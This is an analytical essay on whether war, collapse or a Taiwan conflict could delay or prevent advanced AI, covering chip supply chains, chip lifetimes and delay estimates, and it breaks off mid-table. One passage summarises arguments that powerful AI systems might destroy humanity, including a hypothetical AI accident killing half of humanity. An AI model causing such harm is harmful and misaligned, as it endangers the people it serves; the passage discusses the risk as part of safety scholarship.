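# War, disaster and the collapse of civilisation as obstacles to advanced AI

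## What would it mean for a collapse to prevent advanced AI?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as people can. No system in use in December 2026 meets that description, though several heads of leading AI companies expect one within a few years. Such forecasts usually assume that society keeps functioning, with power stations running, factories making chips and researchers coming to work. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask them to assume this. A large war, or a disaster on the same scale, could make that assumption false. It might delay advanced AI by a few years or by a century, or prevent it permanently, and these outcomes are very different for anyone planning around AI's arrival.

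Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He expected AI to surpass people "at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential trend in its progress continues, "which is not certain". The next month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. The other part, about 5%, covered turmoil inside the companies and an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. Even in that case, Amodei spoke of a ten-year delay and did not suggest that the work would end.

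### Chalmers's argument and its condition

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the condition into the argument itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, started from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would so set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has four steps:

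1. Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose both timescales out of caution. Advanced AI falls somewhere between Chalmers's AI and AI+, so a catastrophe that prevented it would have to interrupt step 1 or the beginning of step 2.

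Chalmers offers two reasons for step 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as the brain does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Step 2 depends on an "extendible method", Chalmers's term for a method that people can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, but brain simulation on its own may not, because making the copy more faithful would not make it more intelligent.

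Step 3 is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, and let δ be the margin by which it exceeds its maker. If every system AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough generations will reach superintelligence. The argument depends on the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain leads to 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the compounded gain never exceeds about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised an objection of this kind, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the fixed minimum δ excludes a shrinking series by definition. Critics can still doubt that real systems would keep improving by at least δ.

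Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names three kinds: disasters, disinclination (nobody wants to go on) and active prevention (somebody stops the work). He gives nuclear war as an example of a disaster, and says he cannot rule out that a global war would end technological progress before AI arrives. But he thinks motivational defeaters, which include both disinclination and active prevention, are more likely than disasters or resource shortages. He states this judgement in one sentence and gives no estimate to support it.

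Collapse counts as a disaster. War is harder to classify, because Chalmers also lists military force as a means of active prevention. A government that bombed a rival's data centres to halt its AI programme would be engaged in active prevention, but if the rival responded with nuclear weapons, the result would also be a disaster.

Chalmers claims that people have the capacity to create superintelligence, and that only bad circumstances or a lack of will would stop them. The qualifier "absent defeaters" does not make this argument empty, because he does not define a defeater as whatever prevents superintelligence. The argument leaves open how likely bad circumstances are. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and settled for the conditional conclusion. In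 his view, nothing internal to AI research can resolve this. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how factories make chips and what past wars did to science.

Chalmers also admits to a blurry line between circumstances that keep people from using a capacity and circumstances in which they never had it. The distinction matters little for his purposes but a great deal for a collapse. A chip designer in a blackout can still design chips once the power returns, but her great-grandchildren would have to acquire that capacity again if they grew up without engineering schools or factories.

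### Collapse, regression and three outcomes

Civilisational collapse means a lasting worldwide loss of industry, large-scale trade and working states, short of human extinction. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, notes that some specialists reserve "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill a substantial share of humanity without ending it, and "existential risk" for extinction and other events with obvious long-term consequences. The formal definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By that definition, a collapse is existential only if humanity never recovers from it.

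Technological regression is narrower than collapse. It means that a society loses the ability to make or do something it once could. A worldwide collapse would almost certainly cause regression, but regression can also happen in peacetime, for example if the last engineers who know how to run a certain machine retire without training anyone. Regression alone might be enough to prevent advanced AI, since a world that kept its farms, hospitals and governments but lost the ability to make advanced chips could stall before developing it.

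A catastrophe that interferes with AI development can have three outcomes.

| Outcome | When advanced AI arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months or years late | A blockade cuts off new chips for two years, and laboratories make do with the ones they have |
| Setback | Generations late | A nuclear war ruins the industrial countries, and the survivors' great-grandchildren build the next chip factory |
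| Prevention | Never | The survivors' descendants farm and trade for as long as the species lasts, and nobody builds a computer industry again |

Whether a delay falsifies a forecast depends on the forecast's deadline. A ten-year delay could easily falsify Amodei's prediction, but it would make no difference to Chalmers's conclusion, which allows centuries and might still hold after a setback of four or five generations. People arguing about whether war would "stop" AI can misunderstand each other in this way, when one side is thinking of the next decade and the other of the whole future.

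### What "never" requires

Prevention is a much stronger claim than setback, and a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps to show how much stronger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes permanent stagnation as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. It comes in three forms:

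- Unrecovered collapse: humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capacity and never regains it.
- Plateau: progress levels off somewhat above the present level and far below maturity.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers, over and over, without end.

A plateau could happen in peacetime, while the other two forms involve catastrophe. None of the three rules out advanced AI, even if it is permanent, because technological maturity lies far beyond advanced AI. A civilisation might build advanced AI and then collapse. Recurrent collapse prevents advanced AI only if every recovery ends too early. Suppose that each recovery has a one-in-ten chance of reaching advanced AI before the next collapse, independently of the others. The chance that none of n recoveries succeeds is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. One in ten is only an illustration,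 but with any fixed chance above zero, the probability that every recovery fails approaches zero as the number of recoveries grows. Repeated collapse would therefore prevent advanced AI only if each collapse made the next recovery harder, or if reaching advanced AI were nearly impossible from the start.

Three other philosophers use the word "plateau" differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one of the premises to fail. In the plateau stories the systems never become powerful enough to be a threat. A technical plateau occurs if the science proves too hard. A cultural plateau occurs if humanity bans the research, and the ban would have to hold for thousands of years. (In the two remaining stories powerful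 systems do arrive, and humanity survives either because their goals give them no reason to destroy it or because people can detect and disable the dangerous ones.)

A technical plateau could prevent advanced AI without a catastrophe, and so could two of the three routes to a ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe, public reflection and persuasion by AI systems themselves. The third route is an accident in which an AI system does so much harm that governments agree to stop. In the most extreme example, it kills half of humanity and the survivors outlaw AI. Cappelen and colleagues note that larger accidents are more likely to produce a ban but less likely to happen. The accident would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and one that engineers could not easily have prevented by adjusting the system. They cite as precedents the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development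 of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which held back nuclear power in the United States. They concede that the lessons of such accidents have never shaped a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

The four stories do not cover conventional war, nuclear war or natural pandemics. Cappelen and colleagues mention such threats in a footnote as further things humanity must survive. In their December 2025 replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that the United States and China might enter a nuclear conflict over an AI race and never develop powerful AI. They answer that they meant to think through the ways of surviving AI, and accept that their list may be incomplete.

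Their definition of survival probably explains part of the gap. They count near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, as a failure to survive. A collapse deep and long enough to rule out advanced AI could easily meet that description. It would make their first premise false, though few people would want to call it survival.

### What remains to be prevented in December 2026

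When Chalmers wrote in 2010, most of the work needed to reach advanced AI still had to be done. He took software to be the main bottleneck, thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. A world war that year would have interrupted the field while researchers were still looking for a method.

Much of the progress towards advanced AI has already been made. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Early in 2026 Amodei told Patel that models were already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but warned that this is a weak measure and well short of doing 90% of a software engineer's job. He also said that models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student, and were now beginning to do doctoral and professional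 work, with coding further ahead.

Progress is less certain where results are hard to check. Amodei called the frontier "a little bit uneven" and had some doubt about work such as fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, though he was almost certain that there is a reliable path to AI doing it. Patel was more sceptical about the effects so far, and saw no surge in new software to match the amount of code that models write. AI research involves both work that is quick to check, such as getting code to run, and work that can take much longer to judge, such as developing research ideas.

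Systems this uneven do not fit neatly on a single scale of intelligence from AI to AI+. Chalmers allowed for that with a second version of the argument, which drops the scale. It needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, that systems can use to build other systems with more of it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate today. A collapse that came before AI systems could carry on that research without people would leave the remaining work to survivors, who would need laboratories, chips and electricity to do it.

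A collapse in the near future would therefore interrupt the last part of the path to advanced AI, although nobody knows how long that part is. Unlike a collapse in 2010, it would also leave behind trained models. These are files of numbers that anyone with a copy and suitable working computers can run without repeating the training, so how much survivors could use them depends first on how much hardware and power is left.

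## What does AI development need to keep going?

Training AI models, running them and testing new ideas all require AI chips, which are processors that do very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers have to design the chips, a factory has to print them with machines that only one company makes, and someone has to install them in a data centre with enough power. All of this takes skilled people and a great deal of money. Losing some of these inputs, such as power, would stop the chips already in use, but losing others, such as the factories, would only cut off the supply of new chips, and AI development could continue for years on those that remained.

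### Making the chips

Most AI chip designers are American. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that chips designed by Nvidia supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google came second, with Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei further behind. Chip designers also rely on specialised software, and MacroPolo, a website on China's economy, lists the software of two companies, Cadence and Synopsys, as a weak point in the supply chain. Design is still probably the easiest link to replace, because Nvidia has several competitors and a factory can keep using the files of a finished design if the designers disappear.

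Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines that print the finest features, smaller than a virus, onto silicon. According to MacroPolo, one machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. That build time assumes that ASML and its suppliers are intact. A newcomer would first have to learn how to make such a machine, which would presumably take much longer. Seizing existing machines might not help either, because ASML reportedly builds in a switch that can disable them remotely (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*).

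A fab uses these machines to turn silicon wafers into chips. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations), according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC makes nearly all of the AI chips among them. The company has repeatedly expanded its plans for Arizona since 2020, but by May 2026 only one of the six fabs planned there was running. New fabs evidently take years even when TSMC's own engineers are in charge, and replacing Taiwan's whole output would be a much bigger job.

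AI companies could buy some of the advanced logic chip production that now goes to phones and ordinary computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Fabs outside Taiwan make roughly 10%, so they could have covered most of what AI needed that year if AI companies had outbid all other buyers. However, designers would have to adapt their chips to another manufacturer's process, which takes time, and AI's share of demand is rising.

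AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised kind that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three companies are effectively sold out and that the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. If even buyers with that much money have to wait until 2028, it would be very hard to replace a lost supplier's output quickly.

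The last step is packaging, which joins the logic chip to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does this for the leading AI chips, so Taiwan is a weak point here too. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the bottleneck eased over the following year as TSMC added capacity. Packaging capacity seems quicker to expand than memory production, at least for a company that already knows how to do the work.

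Fabs also need materials from many countries, and some of these materials have few sources. For example, Chinese companies supply nearly all of the world's gallium and germanium. The Stimson Center warns that new sources of such minerals take a long time to develop, and points to Japan's 15-year effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

### Data centres, electricity, people and money

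Most finished AI chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Data centre buildings can be replaced fairly quickly, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Replacing the chips inside them is harder, because chips make up much of the cost of a site.

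A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Many separate grids supply this power, so no single failure could cut all of it off. Local connections can be very slow to build. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that some housing developers in West London learned in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because data centres had taken up local capacity. He also notes that a large power plant can sometimes be arranged faster than the high-voltage lines to carry its output. Power cuts do not usually destroy chips, so the chips can resume work when the electricity returns.

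AI development also needs skilled people, who are harder to count. Taiwan's chip industry has more than 300 companies close to one another, and the Stimson Center cites its specialised workforce as one reason other countries struggle to copy it. Kumar reports that the United States has considered plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers if China invades, which suggests that American planners think the fabs' equipment would be of limited use without them. AI researchers are fewer and more mobile than chip workers, and they cluster around San Francisco, London and a few Chinese cities. Training replacements for either group takes years, and longer if the experienced people who would teach them are gone.

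Funding for AI development could disappear without any physical damage. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending on this scale depends on investors who expect large returns. Marciniak compares it with the telecommunications boom, when American companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. The fibre-optic cables from that boom carried internet traffic for many years. AI chips would not last as long, but they too would keep running after a financial crash.

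### How long would the existing chips last?

The chips already in data centres are a stock, and the new chips that arrive each year are a flow. Let C be installed compute, F the compute that new chips add per year, and δ the yearly failure rate. Then:

dC/dt = F − δC

If the flow stops, F is zero and the stock shrinks as C(t) = C₀e^(−δt). Half of it is left after about 0.69/δ years.

At present, far more compute is added each year than is lost. Epoch AI reports that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. Two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was therefore less than a year old. If a fifth of all chips failed each year, about 30% of 2025's production would be enough to replace them. Even then, a catastrophe that destroyed two thirds of the world's chip production would roughly halt the growth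 of the stock, not shrink it.

Estimates of δ vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.3 per year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips ran for an average of 2.8 years before a failure. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, a midpoint between Titan and Meta's more recent training of the model Llama 3.1. In that training run, 16,384 chips had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every nine years. The computer scientist David Bader, in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), gives a failure rate of about 9% a year.

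| Basis for the estimate | δ per year | Years until half the stock is left | Share left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, as used in *GATE* | 0.30 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Epoch AI's five-year average life | 0.20 | 3.5 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 training run | 0.11 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Bader | 0.09 | 7.7 | 70% |

The high values of δ are probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI points out that the failures on Titan and in the Llama run did not necessarily destroy the chip, so real lifetimes should be longer. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke found that over 95% of the best-cooled chips in the Titan data survived three years. He also traced the popular claim that AI chips last at most three years to an anonymous source in a paid interview. But today's chips use more power than Titan's did, and a society in crisis might not keep them cool or have spare parts. The equation also simplifies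 by assuming a constant failure rate. If most chips wear out at around five years old, a young stock would lose few at first and then many at once.

The much shorter lifetimes cited in discussions of AI companies' finances measure how long a chip is worth using, not how long it can run. Bader puts a chip's useful life for training at 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a modern chip's release and the last leading model trained on it. Owners usually retire chips this early because better ones have come out. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a newer chip does more work for the same electricity, so the old one eventually isn't worth its power bill. If nobody could make new chips, owners would no longer have this reason to retire old ones and would run them until they broke.

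Much of the existing stock of AI chips would still work after a few years without new production, but little of it would after a generation. At a failure rate of 0.1 per year, about 5% of the chips would still work after 30 years, and at 0.2 per year, about 0.25% would, so survivors of a long collapse could not count on having working AI hardware.

### How much delay would a freeze cause?

Even if no chips failed, the stock would stop growing, and growth in compute has driven much of AI's recent progress. The other main driver is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute. Researchers often combine the two into "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the logarithm of compute grows by g per year and the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency grows by a, the logarithm of effective compute grows by g + a.

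Now suppose that compute stays frozen for T years while algorithms improve as before. By the end, effective compute is behind its old path by gT. If growth then resumes at its old rate, the field stays behind by the time it would have taken to cover that distance:

delay = T · g/(g + a)

If compute and algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, a four-year freeze in compute growth delays progress by two years. Chip failures during the freeze raise the compute shortfall from gT to (g + δ)T, where g is the growth rate of compute, δ is the rate at which chips fail, and T is the length of the freeze. At current growth rates and a δ of 0.2, this adds only about three months to the delay.

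The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold per year, so g is about 1.6. It gives a range of 2- to 6-fold per year for algorithmic efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold, based on the falling cost of running open models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10-fold when better data and later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A four-year freeze would delay progress by 2.4 years if algorithms improve 3-fold per year and by 1.6 years if they improve 10-fold. Ho's full interval gives a delay of 1.2 to 2.8 years.

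The formula applies to milestones reached after the freeze ends, and nearer ones are delayed less. If algorithms account for half of progress, a milestone that was one year away would take two years on algorithms alone. It would arrive one year late, before the freeze ended. If advanced AI is as close as some company heads believe, even a long halt in chip production might not delay it by much.

If chip production stopped, the largest training runs could still keep growing for a while. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the top laboratories. A laboratory with enough money, or a government with emergency powers, could take over chips that now do other work and use them for training.

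### Where the formula fails

The weak assumption is that algorithms would improve at the same rate during the freeze. Let a′ be the rate of algorithmic progress while compute is frozen. The delay then becomes:

delay = T · (g + a − a′)/(g + a)

If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, a four-year freeze in compute still causes a two-year delay when algorithms improve as fast during the freeze as before it (a′ = a). The delay rises to three years if algorithmic progress slows by half, and to the full four years if it stops. It falls to zero if algorithmic progress doubles. Most of the disagreement about how a chip shortage would affect AI is about how fast algorithms would improve during the shortage (a′).

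One reason to expect a lower a′ is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas get to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When E stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero. In this model, a four-year freeze in E eventually delays progress by close to four years.

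Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to a milder case, in which OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028, in line with the company's own projections. They measured an AI system's ability by how long a person would need for the software tasks it can complete. In the model, the slowdown delays one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. They also checked part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that ability rose with training compute roughly as predicted. That check does not test the more important assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress.

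A second reason is that some improvements only help at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a freeze. Between 2017 and 2025, training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the scale laboratories were using, but it would have risen only 155-fold at a fixed, small scale. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, so a′ would be roughly half of a, and a four-year freeze would delay progress by about three years.

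This evidence is limited because the experiments behind it used far less compute than real training runs, so their results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and in the later stages of training, which may now matter more. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Forethought adds that a freeze at today's scale might leave researchers with many untried ideas that work only at that scale.

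AI systems could raise a′. They now do part of the research, and their share is growing quickly. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in the teams working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share of working days on which contributors completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. Neither figure measures how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems can find better methods with few experiments, progress might speed up even with no new chips, which some forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption. AI systems also run on chips, so in a shortage, using them for research would leave less compute for the experiments they design.

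Two to four years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how long a four-year freeze would delay advanced AI. The delay could be shorter than two years if people and AI systems become much better at research in the meantime.

### Which losses would matter most

The table orders the inputs by how soon their loss would slow AI development. Several of the times are rough judgements, especially those for replacing a supplier with no competitor.

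| Input lost | When the loss would bite | How long a replacement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within hours or days | Days for a simple fault, years for major new lines |
| Data centres | At once, in proportion to the sites lost | Under two years for the buildings, longer if chips are scarce |
| AI researchers | Within weeks | Years, less if AI systems can do their work |
| Money | Within months | As soon as investors or governments return |
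| Memory and packaging | Within months, as stocks of parts run out | One year to several |
| Wafer fabrication | Within months, as finished wafers run out | Several years |
| EUV machines | After a year or more, as fabs fail to expand and machines break down | 18 months per machine from ASML, perhaps a decade or more without it |
| Chip design | After a year or more, since fabs can keep making old designs | A few years |

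EUV machines would take the longest to replace, followed by wafer fabrication, while money would be among the quickest. A loss of electricity would be felt soonest, but a disaster would have to hit many grids at once to stop AI work worldwide. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, would be the hardest company to replace, though the machines it has already delivered would keep fabs running for some time. Wafer fabrication is the most exposed input overall, because its loss would be felt within months and last for years, and about 90% of the most advanced production is in Taiwan, within range of China's missiles.

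## Would a war over Taiwan stop AI or delay it?

A war over Taiwan would probably delay advanced AI by one to five years if it destroyed the island's chip factories, and by less if they survived. Losing Taiwan alone is very unlikely to prevent advanced AI, because the knowledge and machines needed to make chips also exist elsewhere, though in much smaller quantities.

China regards Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan but avoids saying whether it would fight to defend the island. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five paths for the next five years, from a lasting peace to a war between the United States and China. It considered a further slow rise in tension most likely, and gave both a full blockade and a war a low probability for now.

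### How a conflict would reach the chip supply

In a blockade, China would use ships and aircraft to stop traffic to and from Taiwan without landing troops. It might start with something milder, such as customs inspections of ships in the strait. A full blockade would stop exports of finished chips and imports of fuel and materials, so fabs might have to shut down even if nobody attacked them. Bloomberg Economics models a one-year blockade for simplicity but expects a real one to end much sooner. After it ended, idle fabs could need months to restart exports.

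Makers of phones and cars would run out of chips within weeks. AI data centres could keep running on the chips they had already installed, but they couldn't add more. If a six-month blockade were followed by three months of restarting production, the stock of AI chips would stop growing for about nine months. A freeze in compute probably delays AI progress by half to all of the freeze's length, so advanced AI would arrive roughly five to nine months late.

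Even if the fabs survived an invasion, China would struggle to run them. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) point out that TSMC needs lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, specialty chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe. China would also need TSMC's engineers. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that many of them would cooperate, or that China could easily replace them. If a peace settlement brought foreign suppliers back, production might resume within a year or two. Without those suppliers, the rest of the world would lose nearly all of Taiwan's chip supply, much as it would if the fabs were destroyed.

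Fighting could also destroy the fabs, even if neither side aimed at them. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so some damage may be unavoidable. Cyberattacks could cut off a fab's power or water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. The 62% is lower than the Stimson Center's figure of about 90%, probably because it covers a wider range of chips. In the war scenario, China also stops its own chip exports, and shipping problems and material shortages disrupt fabs in other countries. Outside China, production falls by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in other industries that use chips.

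If AI companies' chip supply also fell by 75%, their stock of chips would roughly stop growing. A quarter of the chips added during 2025 is about 17% of the stock at the end of that year, close to the 10% to 20% that might fail each year. The war in Bloomberg's scenario would therefore affect AI much as a freeze in compute would, unless AI companies outbid other buyers for the remaining chips.

The model leaves out some of the worst possibilities. It assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

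### How long would it take to replace Taiwan's fabs?

Estimates of how long a war would disrupt chip supply range from under two years to about fifteen. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Tom's Hardware reported an expert's warning that one well-placed Chinese missile could make new iPhones unobtainable for three years.

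Twenty months may be a fair estimate of how long Samsung or Intel would need to match TSMC's technology, but it is probably too short for replacing the volume of chips that Taiwan makes. TSMC's own expansion in Arizona has been slow, and a competitor would have to build fabs faster than that, without TSMC's experience, while every other chipmaker was trying to buy the same machines.

The 15-year prediction dates from 2022 and assumes that the world loses Taiwan's engineers along with its factories. New fabs can take years to raise their yield, the share of chips that work, to a good level, and TSMC's staff are unusually good at doing this. Fabs in other countries also depend on Taiwanese materials. These problems are serious, but 15 years still seems too long. Even in the first year of Bloomberg's war scenario, a quarter of the chip supply for advanced electronics survives outside China.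 For output to stay at the level of the early 2000s, most of the surviving fabs would also have to stop, and governments would have to go more than a decade without managing to restart them.

The surviving fabs are very uneven:

- **Arizona:** TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025, including some for Nvidia. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, noted that these chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. They did not expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.
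- **Intel:** The company holds more than 70% of the market for PC processors. For this reason Bloomberg expects PC makers to lose only 30% to 40% of their revenue in a war, while smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%.
- **South Korea:** Samsung is the main producer besides TSMC of chips at 5 nanometres and below, and makes about a third of the processors for its own phones. South Korea is also the main source of high-bandwidth memory. But it is close to the fighting, and its economy shrinks by 23% in the war scenario.
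- **Japan:** Its main contribution is chemicals and machines for other countries' fabs. Japan's economy shrinks by 14.7% in the same scenario, partly because of damage to shipping.

American chipmaking capacity should grow. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, reports that TSMC is now spending $250 billion on ten American plants. President Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) casts doubt on this because the expansion faces shortages of labour and water.

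If the fabs in Taiwan were destroyed, AI companies could outbid phone makers for much of the surviving production, and they need only a small share of the world's advanced chips. But they would also have to find somewhere outside Taiwan to package the chips. A freeze of two to five years therefore seems more likely than one of 20 months or 15 years.

The table gives the resulting delays. The lengths of the freezes are rough judgements, except in the last row.

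| Scenario | How long AI compute stops growing | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month blockade, fabs intact | About 9 months | 5 to 9 months |
| One-year blockade, fabs intact | About 15 months | 8 to 15 months |
| Invasion, fabs intact, foreign suppliers return | 1 to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed or without suppliers | 2 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| The 15-year prediction | 15 years | 7 to 15 years |

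The ten-year delay Dario Amodei suggests would require a freeze of ten to twenty years, so his estimate is among the most pessimistic. A freeze that long would also be harder to endure because, if 10% to 20% of chips failed each year, only about 4% to 21% of today's chips would still work after 15 years.

A war could in principle speed AI up, if governments spent enough on military AI research to make up for the lost chips. Traders in a small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance of this at 18%. Only 15 people had traded, using 627 units of play money, so the figure reflects little more than the opinions of a few enthusiasts. One of them argued that the war would be too short for extra research to outweigh the loss of chips. The market counts only if there is a war, and its result depends on a separate forecast of when artificial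 general intelligence will arrive.

### Would the war come before advanced AI?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters have neglected the possibility of a war over Taiwan before advanced AI arrives, and that when they do consider a war, they usually imagine AI would cause it. But China has wanted the island since long before modern AI. Xi Jinping, China's leader, may want to secure his legacy by taking it in his lifetime, and may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken China later. China is also building special landing barges and practising with civilian ferries. If advanced AI arrives only in the 2030s, a war could easily start before either government pays much attention to AI.

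The essay's main example is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's overall forecasts do not mention a conflict. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on China's AI programme. The forecasters Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among the exceptions, and put the chance that war derails progress at 30%. The essay accepts that a model may leave out such shocks, but asks forecasters to state the omission and estimate how likely the shocks are.

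The importance of this question depends on how likely a war is. The essay, written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, quotes Manifold odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in spring 2026, with about 1,000 traders. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 13% in summer 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Metaculus, which hosts *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), has also published forecasts for later years and for a blockade.

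| Event | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
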